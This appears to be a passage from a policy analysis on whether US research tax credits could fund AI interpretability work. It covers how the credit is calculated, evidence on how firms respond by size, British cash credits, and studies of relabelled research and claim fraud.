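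It is also unclear how the four tests apply to work that an AI system does. Two KPMG tax advisers point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026) that there is no guidance or case law on AI-written code. They argue that an AI tool changes how research is done but not its purpose, and that experimentation may become more important because engineers have to test several machine-generated designs. They advise companies to record the designs they rejected and to show that a person directed the work. Their profession makes money from successful claims, so they have a reason to read the rules generously. A developer whose agents choose the hypotheses as well as run the experiments would find it harder to show that a person directed the work.

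### How is the credit calculated?

A company chooses between two versions of the credit each year:

- regular credit = 20% × (this year's qualifying spending − base amount)
- simplified credit = 14% × (this year's qualifying spending − half the average of the previous three years)

The base amount for the regular credit is a fixed percentage of the company's average revenue over the previous four years. For companies founded after 1988, the percentage is 3 percent for the first five years and then moves towards the company's own ratio of research to revenue. But the base amount cannot be less than half of the current year's qualifying spending. For a young AI developer with average revenue of $2 billion and qualifying research spending of $1 billion, 3 percent of revenue would be $60 million, so the minimum raises the base to $500 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that this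 minimum applies to nearly all firms, which is why the 20 percent credit usually equals 10 percent of total qualifying spending.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million, $200 million and $400 million on qualifying research in three successive years, and $1,000 million in the fourth. The average of the first three years is $233.3 million, and half of that is $116.7 million. The simplified credit for the fourth year is 14 percent of the $883.3 million spent above that amount, or about $123.7 million. The regular credit could pay at most $100 million, so this developer would choose the simplified one.

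A company that had spent $1,000 million every year would have a base of $500 million and a simplified credit of $70 million. The fast-growing developer gets much more for the same research spending because its past spending was low. If it had planned to spend $800 million in the fourth year regardless of the tax rules, $95.7 million of its credit is a windfall.

*Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther 2022), an earlier Congressional Research Service report, finds no evidence that the base amount accurately reflects what a company would have spent without the credit. The 2026 review goes further and concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit on all research would. For an AI company whose research spending doubles every year, the base amount excludes so little of that spending that the simplified credit is already close to a flat one.

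A new company can't use the full formula. If it had no qualifying spending in at least one of the previous three years, its simplified credit is 6 percent of all its current qualifying spending. An interpretability start-up that had $5 million in qualifying spending in its first year would earn a $300,000 credit.

### What does one more dollar of research earn?

The developer in the example gets back about 12.4 percent of its total qualifying spending, but a manager deciding whether to hire another researcher should look at the credit on additional spending. Under the simplified credit, one more dollar of qualifying spending earns 14 cents this year. It also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. The base is half that average, so the base rises by a sixth of a dollar, which reduces the credit by 14 percent of that amount, or about 2.3 cents,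 each year.

Money that a company loses later matters less than money it gets now. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar one year away is worth 1/1.1 dollars today, and so on. The value of the credit on one more dollar is then:

0.14 × [1 − (1/6) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³)] = 0.14 × (1 − 0.414) ≈ 0.082

That is 8.2 cents, well below the advertised 14. The figure doesn't change very much with the discount rate, from 7.6 cents at 5 percent to 9.1 cents at 20 percent. The calculation assumes the company owes enough tax to use its credits at once and keeps claiming them for the next three years.

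The Congressional Research Service also gives an average effective rate of 8.2 percent, but the match with the calculation above is partly a coincidence. It puts the simplified credit alone at about 8 percent, which agrees with that calculation. Its 8.2 percent is an average over both versions of the credit, weighted by how much research companies claim under each. Including the regular credit, at about 10 percent, raises the average, and the discount on contract research lowers it. A developer that uses the simplified credit and can count only 65 percent of its contract research spending would earn only about 5.3 cents on an extra dollar of contract work.

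### How does the deduction change this?

Companies can also deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they incur it. Congress restored this deduction in July 2025 through section 174A, which applies to tax years beginning in 2025 or later. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the deduction over five years, and they still have to spread it over 15 years for foreign research. Foreign research doesn't qualify for the section 41 credit either, so Google DeepMind's work in London gets neither the credit nor the immediate deduction.

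A company can't take the full deduction and the full credit for the same dollar. It must reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit that is 21 percent smaller. The developer with the $123.7 million credit loses a deduction worth $26 million, so it gains a net $97.7 million from the credit. The credit on an extra dollar falls from 8.2 cents to about 6.5 cents.

However, a dollar of research costs a taxpaying company only 79 cents after the deduction, so a credit worth 6.5 cents lowers the after-tax cost of additional research by about 8.2 percent. This is the figure to combine with an elasticity when estimating how much more research companies will do.

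The two tax breaks together are generous by the standards of American tax law. The Congressional Research Service estimates that an ordinary new investment funded by shareholders would face an effective tax rate of 27.2 percent without tax breaks. For research, immediate deduction reduces the rate to 7.8 percent, and adding the credit reduces it to minus 30.3 percent, so the tax system subsidises the investment on balance. Interpretability research gets this treatment in principle, but only at companies that owe enough tax to offset.

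### What if the company owes no tax?

The research credit isn't refundable. It belongs to a group of business credits that together can eliminate only about three quarters of a company's income tax, with a small allowance for the first $25,000. A company can apply unused credits to the previous year's tax or carry them forward for up to 20 years. Most of the money goes to large firms. In 2013, corporations with at least $250 million in revenue made 14 percent of the claims but received 85 percent of the total value.

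Waiting makes the credit much less valuable. If a company can't use a $10 million credit for five years, the credit is worth $6.2 million today at a 10 percent discount rate, and nothing if the company fails first. The incentive to do more research falls too. Suppose a loss-making developer will use all its stored credits in five years. One more dollar of research adds 14 cents to those credits, but it also raises the base used to calculate the credit in later years, which takes away 7 cents. The remaining 7 cents is worth only 4.3 cents today, about half of what a profitable rival gets for the same research.

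Past losses can delay the credits further. Once a company becomes profitable, it can generally use old losses to cancel up to 80 percent of its taxable income each year. A developer with very large past losses and $1 billion in annual taxable profit would have $200 million of taxable income after deducting losses. It would owe $42 million in tax, of which research credits could cover about $31.5 million. Using up $500 million of stored credits would take 16 years at that rate, or less time if profits were higher.

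A start-up can also use up to $500,000 of research credit a year, for at most five years, against the payroll taxes it owes as an employer. To qualify, it must have yearly receipts below $5 million and none from more than five years ago. This works quite well for a small interpretability company that employs researchers before it has many customers. It is useless to a frontier developer, and a specialist start-up loses it once its yearly receipts reach $5 million, even if it is still losing money.

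### Which AI companies can use the credit now?

A company that reports an accounting loss can still owe tax, because its accounts and its tax return follow different rules. A start-up with $10 million in revenue and $12 million in domestic research spending in 2024 would have lost $2 million. Under that year's rules, however, it could deduct only a tenth of its research costs in the first year, or $1.2 million, so it would have had $8.8 million of taxable income and owed $1.85 million before any credits. Under section 174A, the same company would have a $2 million tax loss and owe nothing.

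Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, contains the company's first detailed public accounts. They show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Anthropic didn't spend this money, and a company generally can't deduct such a charge from its taxable income. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

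The company later made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). None of these figures is taxable income either. For tax purposes, companies deduct the shares they give employees at their value when the employees receive them, which can be far more than the cost in the accounts if the share price has risen. Anthropic's valuation has risen greatly, so it may report large tax losses even if its operations become profitable.

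Anthropic will therefore probably have to save much of its research credit for later. The delay makes the credit less valuable, but it shouldn't leave the company short of money for research, because it had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI's tax position looks worse. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to capefearadvisors, which takes the figures from press reports on OpenAI's audited accounts. The roughly $40 billion difference between the two losses comes largely from revaluing investors' claims on the company, as at Anthropic. The operating loss alone exceeded OpenAI's revenue, so the company probably owed little income tax and gained little from the research credit that year.

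Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is in a much better position because it is very profitable. Alphabet and five other companies received 42 percent of the federal tax breaks that went to 706 profitable American corporations in 2025, according to ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks*. That total includes many breaks besides the research credit, but a company that expects to owe tax this year can count on a credit for a new interpretability researcher in the United States much sooner than OpenAI can.

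Even profitable companies have less tax to offset than they used to. According to ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*, 706 corporations paid an average federal rate of 10.4 percent on their American profits in 2025, about half the statutory rate. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, reports that spending on AI is a large part of the reason, because the 2025 law lets companies write off chips and data centres quickly. These write-offs reduce the tax bill before any credits apply, so a company that builds enough data centres could have little tax left for its research credits to offset.

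Published tax rates can also be misleading. Meta reported an effective rate of 2 percent for the first nine months of 2026, but Gioino calculates that it would have been about 17 percent without a one-time $8 billion benefit from a Treasury notice on the corporate minimum tax.

### What does Britain do differently?

Britain pays its research credit in cash to companies that owe no tax. Under the main scheme, for accounting periods that began in or after April 2024, a company receives a credit of 20 percent on all its qualifying spending, without subtracting a base amount. The credit is taxable, so a company that pays the main corporation tax rate of 25 percent keeps £15 for every £100 of qualifying spending. A loss-making company has 19 percent withheld and can collect £16.20. Wages, rented computing and data costs all qualify.

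Small and medium-sized companies can get more if they make a loss and spend at least 30 percent of their total costs on research. They add 86 percent to their research costs when they calculate their loss, then exchange the loss for a cash payment worth 14.5 percent of it. A company that spends £10 million on research can claim a loss of £18.6 million and receive up to £2.7 million in cash. Both schemes cap the amount a company can collect based on its payroll taxes. The cap could matter for a firm that spends mostly on computing, though many firms that develop their own intellectual property are exempt.

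A comparable American start-up with $10 million of qualifying spending would earn $600,000 in its first year, but it could use at most $500,000 of that against payroll taxes and would have to carry the rest forward. The British scheme also gives a larger incentive for additional work, because an extra £1 of research earns a profitable company 15 pence after tax, compared with about 6.5 cents for an extra dollar in the United States. The British scheme is expensive because it pays cash on all research, and it has had serious trouble with error and fraud. But it gets money to companies while they are still losing money, and Google DeepMind's interpretability research in London can qualify on the same terms as the rest of its British research.

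## How much extra research do R and D tax credits produce?

The federal credit lowers the after-tax cost of additional research by about 8.2 percent for a developer that can use it immediately. The amount of extra research depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage by which research spending rises when its after-tax cost falls by one percent. A developer would do about 8.2 percent more research if the elasticity is 1, but only about 2.5 percent more if it is 0.3.

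### What does a public dollar buy?

A simple formula turns an elasticity into value for money. Suppose a company would spend R on research without any credit, and the government offers a flat credit at rate c on all its research. If the elasticity is e, spending rises by e × c × R, to R × (1 + e × c). The government pays c on the whole of that amount, so:

extra research per public dollar = (e × c × R) / (c × R × (1 + e × c)) = e / (1 + e × c)

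If the elasticity is 1, a 25 percent credit leads a company that would have spent $100 million on research to spend $125 million. The Treasury pays $31.25 million and gets $25 million of extra research, so each dollar of credit produces 80 cents of extra research. That figure is 44 cents with an elasticity of 0.5 and $1.58 with an elasticity of 2.6.

In the example, the company's own spending falls from $100 million to $93.75 million after the credit. Whenever a public dollar produces less than a dollar of extra research, some of the public money is replacing private money. With a 25 percent credit, a company spends more of its own money only if its elasticity is above about 1.33.

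Other versions of the formula give somewhat different answers. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) uses e / (1 − c × (1 − e)), which measures the effect of slightly raising an existing credit. For a 25 percent credit, it gives 57 cents, $1 and $1.86 for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2.6. The simpler formula gives more cautious estimates, and it compares a new credit with no credit, which is the choice Congress would face over interpretability. A well-chosen base amount would improve the result under either formula.

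### Why do small firms respond so strongly?

The best-known recent estimate comes from a British reform. In August 2008 Britain raised the size limits for its more generous research tax relief, doubling the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) compared firms just below the new asset limit with firms just above it, using their assets in 2007, before firms had much reason to adjust their size. The two groups were similar before the reform, but afterwards the firms below the limit did more research and filed more patents.

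Being below the limit raised a firm's average research spending by about £60,400 a year. But it raised the chance of getting the better rate by only about 35 percentage points, because the rules also counted sales and staff, and some firms outgrew the limits. Dividing £60,400 by 0.353 gives an effect of about £171,200 for a firm that got the better rate, compared with average spending of £74,000 before the reform. As percentages of the midpoint between the old and new levels, research spending rose by 107 percent and its cost fell by 27 percent, which gives an elasticity of about 4.

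The estimated elasticity has changed between versions of the study. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, the first working paper (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016), put it at 2.6, while Appelt and colleagues quote 4.1 from the 2023 published article. The 2020 draft could rule out only elasticities below 1.1. Its sample had almost 6,000 firms, but only 329 of them reported any research in the three years after the reform, so a small number of firms determined the result. The safest conclusion is that the elasticity was above 1 for these firms.

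A shortage of cash explains much of the response. In the 2020 draft, the effects were significant only in industries where firms held little cash relative to their capital. Among firms that were not short of cash, the elasticity was 1.3. The published article, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), also concludes that financially constrained firms drive the large effects. The reform also coincided with the financial crisis, when borrowing was unusually hard, though the effect on patents lasted until at least 2015.

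A 2004 Canadian reform supports the same explanation. It gave some small firms a more generous credit, payable in cash, on a larger amount of research. Much of the response came from firms that owed no tax and could now collect money they would otherwise have had to wait for. According to Appelt and colleagues, the study of this reform by Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe implies an elasticity between 0.7 and 4.6. At a 25 percent credit, that means between $0.60 and $2.14 of extra research per public dollar, a range too wide to show whether the credit was good value.

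Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, studied the first decade of the US federal credit using confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991. A firm's credit rate depended on how much research it did, so simply comparing rates with spending would have mixed up cause and effect. Rao instead calculated how each change in the law would have altered a firm's credit if its spending had stayed at its level from two years earlier. A 10 percent cut in the cost of research raised the average firm's research spending as a share of sales by 19.8 percent. Rao calculated that a dollar of credit produced $1.80 of new research. Relabelling may inflate this figure, since qualifying research rose much more than total research in a small sample with data on both.

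Some of the increase was temporary. Small firms responded more strongly than large ones at first but later cut back, and young firms reversed nearly all of their initial increase. Rao suggests the credit may have mainly changed when these firms did their research. A start-up that spends its credit on a short burst of interpretability work might also cut back later.

Rao's average also weights every firm equally, although the top 1 percent of firms did nearly 71 percent of the qualifying research in the sample. An average firm's behaviour is a poor guide to how those top firms behave, and they are much more like a frontier AI developer.

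### Do large firms respond at all?

Appelt and colleagues designed their study to separate large firms from small ones. They combined official research surveys with tax records, grouped firms by country, industry and size, and tracked each group's research spending as governments changed the tax rules between 2000 and 2021. The main estimates cover 14 countries, not including the United States.

The elasticity was 1.3 for firms with 10 to 49 employees and 1.0 for firms with 50 to 249. For firms with 250 or more, it was 0.3, and the researchers couldn't rule out zero. It was essentially zero for large firms in groups that had an unusually high share of research staff. These firms made up 6 percent of those doing research but accounted for more than half of research spending. When the researchers weighted each group by the tax relief it received, a dollar of relief was associated with only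 about 60 cents of extra research.

An earlier report from the same research team, the OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), found a similar gap, with each unit of tax support producing 1.6 units of extra research at small firms, 1.4 at medium-sized firms and 0.4 at large ones. Jacquet and Robin (2021), in *R&D Tax Credits across the European Union*, used data on whole industries in eight countries and found that extra research spending was generally close to the cost of the credit and rarely above it.

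The table applies the simple formula to the main estimates, assuming a flat 25 percent credit.

| Firms studied | Source | Elasticity | Extra research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| British firms near the size limit, first estimate | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016 | 2.6 | $1.58 |
| The same reform, published estimate | Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2023 | 4.1 | $2.02 |
| Average American firm, 1980s | Rao | 2.0 | $1.33 |
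| Small firms, 14 countries | Appelt and colleagues | 1.3 | $0.98 |
| Medium-sized firms, 14 countries | Appelt and colleagues | 1.0 | $0.80 |
| Large firms, 14 countries | Appelt and colleagues | 0.3 | $0.28 |
| Large, research-intensive firms, 14 countries | Appelt and colleagues | about 0 | about $0 |

To test whether large firms seem unresponsive only because they take longer to change their plans, Appelt and colleagues let current spending depend on spending two years earlier. Large firms did adjust more slowly, but even their long-run response was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

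Access to finance is a better explanation for the gap between small and large firms. Research spending goes mostly to salaries, which a bank can't recover if the borrower defaults. Small firms therefore struggle to borrow for research, and tax relief gives them money they couldn't easily raise elsewhere. If this is right, the gap should disappear for research machinery and buildings, which a lender can seize. Tax relief had a large effect on this kind of spending and, as predicted, the effect was about the same for firms of every size.

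That exception could matter for AI, because chips are a major research cost. But unless the tax authority accepts Meta's "pilot model" argument, the American credit excludes the only kind of spending where large firms in this study showed a clear response.

These results also affect how to read official estimates of the American credit. The Congressional Research Service notes that older studies put the elasticity at about 1 and recent ones at 2 to 4, and estimates from these figures that the credit raises research investment by 8.6 to 34.3 percent. The high end relies on studies in which smaller firms dominate, but large firms receive most of the credit's value, so the increase in total research is probably near the low end and may be below it.

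### Which kind of firm is a frontier lab?

A frontier developer has far more than 250 employees and research is the core of its business, so on both measures it belongs in the group with an elasticity of about zero. Appelt and colleagues suggest that these firms can't easily replace their own research with bought technology. An AI developer that cut back on research would soon have an outdated product, so it has to do the research at almost any plausible tax rate.

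However, two of the leading developers are also young and have made large losses, which is unusual for firms of their size. The same study found that the elasticity was about 0.5 larger in groups with younger firms. This is probably because young firms struggle to raise money, but Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, does not. Small firms respond because they are short of cash, and a company can be unprofitable without having that problem.

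Losses also weaken the incentive by delaying the credit. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) found in American companies' tax returns that firms with losses typically couldn't make full use of the research credits and deductions they earned between 2012 and 2016. The 14-country study assumed that every firm had enough profit to use its relief, so its elasticities describe the response to a credit that firms can use immediately. A loss-making developer would respond less to the same headline rate.

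Paying the credit in cash would address this. The OECD estimates that firms respond nearly twice as strongly when loss-making firms can claim a refund, and about three times as strongly when they can set the relief against payroll taxes. But refunds cost the government more, and they wouldn't do much for a company that already has all the money it wants for interpretability.

For frontier developers, an elasticity between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable, so a flat 25 percent credit would produce at most 44 cents of extra research per dollar of credit. This range is an inference from other industries, because none of these studies measured AI developers separately. A small interpretability company with few customers is more like the firms that respond strongly. Goodfire was in that position until investors put in $150 million in early 2026, and it is now probably less short of cash than the firms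 in the British and Canadian studies.

Small firms also have to claim the credit before it can affect them. In the average group that Appelt and colleagues studied, fewer than half of eligible firms did. About 20 percent of firms used a new tax incentive in its first year, and the share grew for another three or four years. Claims were more common where incentives were refundable and where an innovation agency helped run the scheme, and less common where firms had to calculate an increase over past spending. A new interpretability credit would probably start slowly among start-ups, even if the large developers claimed it immediately.

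### How much of the money goes to higher pay?

All the elasticities above measure spending, which can rise without any more research taking place. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that much of the benefit from government support for research goes to scientists and engineers as higher pay. Training a researcher takes years, so in the short run their number is nearly fixed. If a subsidy leads every company to look for more researchers at once, the companies bid up salaries for the same people.

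If a credit raises a developer's spending on interpretability researchers by 10 percent but also raises their pay by 4 percent, the developer gets only about 5.8 percent more work. Higher pay also makes researchers more expensive for universities and non-profits, which may then do less interpretability research.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reply that Britain can attract inventors from abroad, so the number of researchers there is less fixed than it looks. They add that patents rose by about 60 percent after the 2008 reform, alongside spending, which wouldn't have happened if firms had only paid the same people more. International data on research staff support this. Firms that received tax relief hired more people, and higher wages didn't drive their extra spending.

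Both replies are weaker for interpretability. Hiring from abroad would increase research in the United States, but the field as a whole would gain nothing if the recruits already worked on interpretability in London. The British reform affected a few hundred firms spread across the economy, too few to push up pay for researchers in general. An interpretability credit would lead several very rich companies to compete for the same few hundred specialists. Pay would rise less if companies could quickly retrain other AI researchers.

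### Are grants better value than credits?

A government could also give companies research grants, which can be judged by the same measure of extra research per public dollar. If a $1 million grant leads to exactly $1 million of extra research, the company's own spending hasn't changed. Anything above that is extra money from the company.

The OECD found that grants and other direct funding produced about 1.4 units of extra research per unit of public money, the same as tax relief. It also found signs that the two work better together, although most countries don't let a firm claim tax relief on research that a grant has paid for. In the data used by Appelt and colleagues, a dollar of direct support was associated with $1.80 of extra research. But they warn that firms planning to do more research are more likely to apply for grants, so the grants may not have caused all of the increase.

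Studies of grant competitions can deal with that problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Sabrina Howell did this in 2017, using the rankings of small firms that applied for federal energy research grants. The grants significantly increased the winners' patents and later venture capital funding, with larger effects for smaller firms. These outcomes suggest that the grants led to useful work, but they can't be converted into extra research per dollar, so Howell's results don't show whether grants are better value than a credit.

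Neither grants nor tax credits clearly produce more total research. For interpretability, the more important difference is who chooses the projects. With a grant, an agency can pay for a specific project, such as testing whether a monitoring tool detects a model with hidden objectives, but officials may choose badly or favour firms with political connections. A tax credit avoids that risk and usually takes less administration, but the company chooses the projects.

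### Can a credit be worthwhile if it buys little research?

When a credit produces 44 cents of research per dollar, most of the other 56 cents moves from taxpayers to shareholders rather than being wasted. The loss to society comes mainly from the harm that taxes do to the economy, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues illustrate with a figure of 40 cents per dollar raised. On that assumption, to offset the harm, the 44 cents of extra research has to bring other people at least 40 cents of benefit, or roughly a dollar for each dollar of research.

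Ordinary research may well meet that standard. The Congressional Research Service reports that the total return to society is typically two to four times the return to the company that does the research. It calculates that the ideal effective credit rate would be 14 percent if the ratio is two and 21 percent if it is four, compared with 8.2 percent today. These ratios are hard to measure, and they are averages over many kinds of research. Even a high ratio can't justify a credit with an elasticity of zero, because that credit produces no extra research.

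The British reform provides more direct evidence of benefits to other firms. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked at companies that patented in the same technologies as the firms near the size limit, and found no clear effect across all technologies. But in fields with fewer than about 200 patenting firms, extra research at one firm increased a related firm's patents by about 40 percent as much as it increased the first firm's own. Interpretability is also a small field, so one company's findings could plausibly influence many others, but only if the company publishes them, which a tax credit doesn't require.

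### More research of what kind?

These studies measure how much research a company does, but none separates research that makes a product safer from research that makes it more powerful. If an ordinary credit led an AI developer to spend another $100 million on research, the elasticity would not show how much of it went to interpretability.

The limited evidence on which types of research respond to tax incentives is discouraging for long-term work. The OECD found that the incentives had more than three times as large an effect on experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products, as on basic and applied research. The difference was even larger at big companies. A credit might therefore do more to increase interpretability work close to a product, such as building a tool to monitor a model in use, than attempts to understand a whole model.

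A credit for interpretability alone could also produce a stronger response than any of these elasticities imply, because a developer could move researchers to interpretability work without increasing its total budget. Estimates of total research don't measure such shifts, so credits aimed at one field are a better test.

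## Where do R and D tax credits fail?

Rao's estimate that a dollar of credit produced $1.80 of new research came from tax returns, so it includes whatever companies called research when they filed. If a company reports part of its office budget as research, its tax return shows more research even though its laboratory is doing the same work as before. Economists call this relabelling and have worried about it since the 1980s.

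### How much reported research is relabelled?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using a Chinese programme called InnoCom. The programme lets certified high-tech companies pay 15 percent tax on all their profits instead of the standard 25 percent. Since 2008, small companies have had to spend at least 6 percent of their sales on research to qualify, medium-sized companies 4 percent and large companies 3 percent.

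Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million, or 2.5 percent of sales. If it reclassifies 5 million yuan of managers' salaries as research, it reaches the 3 percent threshold and its tax falls from 25 million yuan to 15 million, even though it has hired no new researchers.

The researchers first counted how many companies reported each level of research spending relative to sales. Companies were bunched just above the thresholds, small ones only at 6 percent, medium-sized ones only at 4 percent and large ones only at 3 percent. Before 2008, when every company faced a 5 percent threshold, they bunched there instead. The tax rule was clearly changing what companies reported, but the bunching alone couldn't show whether they were doing more research.

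Chinese accounting rules made it possible to check whether companies reached the threshold only by doing more research. The rules treat research as one kind of administrative expense, alongside managers' pay, business travel and office equipment. Other administrative costs fell abruptly at the threshold, which should not have happened if companies had only done more research. Among large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. There was no such drop at the thresholds that applied to companies of other sizes.

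Part of the drop could be something other than relabelling, because a company might cut its travel budget to pay for real research. To estimate how much was relabelled overall, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company chooses between doing research and relabelling other costs, and fitted it to the Chinese data. They estimate that 24.2 percent of all reported research was relabelled. If companies relabelled only to get the tax cut, relabelling must account for a larger share of the increase in reported research.

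China responded by moving certification from local science offices to national ministries and the tax authority, which audit each applicant. The model suggests that such concentrated checking can work. A scheme with a threshold can buy real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit when relabelling is easy, because inspectors have fewer companies to watch, but the ordinary credit is better value when relabelling is hard. The American credit rewards each relabelled dollar much less than China's tax cut can, but a company doesn't have to be near a threshold to collect it.

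### What did random audits find in Britain?

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 percent of its research tax relief in 2020–21. After fully auditing a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies, HMRC (2023) raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. The estimate for the small and medium-sized company scheme alone was 24.4 percent.

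Most of this didn't look like fraud. Inspectors found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of the sampled claims, and those claims made up less than 5 percent of the money. A quarter came from companies that had done no qualifying research but showed no sign of trying to cheat. Another 19 percent came from companies that had done some research and claimed too much for it.

The scheme for smaller firms did worst, partly because it was more generous than the scheme for large companies and attracted agents who prepared claims in return for a share of the money. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives the example of an agent who persuades the owners of a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research, and takes £1,600 of the £4,000 they receive. A year later HMRC demands the full £4,000 back with interest, so the restaurant ends up worse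 off than if it had never claimed.

Small claims were also the least reliable. Among companies reporting less than £10,000 of research spending, 78 percent of the value claimed was wrong, compared with 13 percent among those reporting more than £1 million. Inspectors had little chance of catching errors in the small claims. In 2020–21, the tax authority received about 89,300 research claims and had about 100 people working on them. By contrast, each of the country's roughly 2,000 largest businesses had its own manager at the authority.

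Britain then cut the rate for small firms in April 2023. Since August 2023, every claim has had to come with a form that describes the research projects and names a responsible company officer and any agent. Previously, around half of claimants had sent no supporting information. The number of compliance staff rose to more than 500, and they checked 17 percent of claims in 2023–24, up from 10 percent the year before. The government also stopped most agents from collecting their clients' payments, because more than 90 percent of claims with signs of fraud had used a bank account belonging to someone other than the claimant.

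The error rate fell sharply, as the estimates from HMRC and its earlier reports show:

| Year | Error and fraud, all research reliefs | Error and fraud, small-firm scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2025–26 (projection) | 5.3% | 11.0% |

The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The pattern of claims suggests that they mostly deterred people who shouldn't have been claiming. Small-firm claims fell by 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23, and the value of claims fell most in the arts and hospitality, where research is rare. But the changes also burdened honest companies. The average check took 246 days in 2023–24, and 23 percent of checks ended without any correction.

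The form alone has not solved the problem. Inspectors completed audits of 334 claims that smaller companies filed after the form became compulsory, and 109 of them, about a third, were partly or wholly wrong.

It is too early to know what the merged scheme has achieved. Most small companies moved into the same scheme as large ones in April 2024. HMRC, the tax authority, projects that error and fraud fell from £253 million in 2024–25 to £131 million in 2025–26 in the small-firm schemes, but rose from £189 million to £344 million in the schemes open to all companies, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The projection assumes that small companies make errors at the same rate in either scheme, and results from random audits of 2025–26 claims probably won't appear until the 2028–29 accounts. The head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has qualified the audit opinion on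 HMRC's accounts every year since 2019–20, partly because of error and fraud in these schemes.

### Why does paying cash attract bad claims?

A credit that can only reduce a tax bill benefits only companies with taxable profits. This excludes most sham companies, but also real start-ups that are losing money. If the government pays the credit in cash, both can collect. According to the auditor's report in HMRC's accounts, the cash payments and generous rates made the British reliefs attractive to people who wanted to abuse them. By July 2023, HMRC had blocked £85 million of fraudulent claims, and investigators had arrested nine people. Some of the criminals had used hijacked businesses.

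Paying claims quickly adds to the risk. A start-up short of cash needs its money quickly, so the British tax authority aims to deal with 85 percent of claims within 40 days. A proper check takes about eight months on average, so some checks have to happen after payment, when the company may already have spent the money.

One partial solution is to link the cash to the company's payroll. In 2021 Britain capped the payment under its small-firm scheme at £20,000 plus three times the company's payroll taxes, to stop foreign companies from routing claims through British firms with hardly any staff. The American offset for start-ups has a similar effect, because a shell company without employees owes no payroll tax. The Congressional Research Service lists extending this offset to larger and older companies as one option for reform, alongside full refunds. An extended offset would help a loss-making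 AI company with many researchers, but do much less for one that spends most of its money on computing.

### What counts as research?

Large companies make fewer outright mistakes. Experienced British caseworkers reviewed 106 claims from large businesses, and their findings imply an error rate of 1.3 percent. This was a desk review rather than a full audit, so it may have missed some errors. Large companies can also afford to argue about what the law means, and an aggressive claim isn't an error if a court accepts it.

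A large amount of credit money can depend on a definition. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) describes *George v. Commissioner*, a case about a poultry producer that ran trials to improve its chickens' health. The U.S. Tax Court ruled in 2026 that the experimental birds could be "pilot models" of a product, so their feed counted as a research supply. But the court allowed only the costs that the producer could support with records made at the time, and it cut the credit rate to 6 percent because the producer lacked good records of its research spending in earlier years.

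The second case involves J.G. Boswell, a group of companies that grows cotton and tomatoes. The IRS argues that Boswell's products are the cotton lint and tomato paste it sells, so a field trial that improves the plants is research on a production process, and only costs above those of normal farming earn the credit. Boswell replies that a plant is also a product, because the law covers things a company uses in its business as well as things it sells. The ruling could greatly change the credit a field trial earns. The case went to trial in November 2025 and was still undecided in June 2026.

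An AI developer could face a similar dispute if its researchers record a model's internal activity while the model answers customers' questions. The developer might claim all the computing as research, and the IRS could reply that the company would have run the model anyway, so only the cost of recording should count.

The exclusion for internal-use software causes further trouble because it has exceptions. The IRS used to send claims involving such software to MITRE, a non-profit with technical specialists, until the government cancelled the contracts.

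A company can reduce the uncertainty by reaching an agreement with the IRS before it files. The agreement can cover the current year and up to four later ones, so it suits a large company with similar claims every year. It settles the question only for that company.

### Who checks the claims?

The United States is introducing a form much like the British one. From the 2026 tax year, most companies that claim the research credit must break down their spending by product or other "business component". Inspectors will be able to compare what a company says about each project with what it spent on it.

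Companies with thousands of projects often examine a random sample and use it to estimate the total. The form's current instructions still require them to report on every project, including those outside the sample. An IRS official admitted in March 2026 that the instructions were wrong on this point, and the agency plans to change them.

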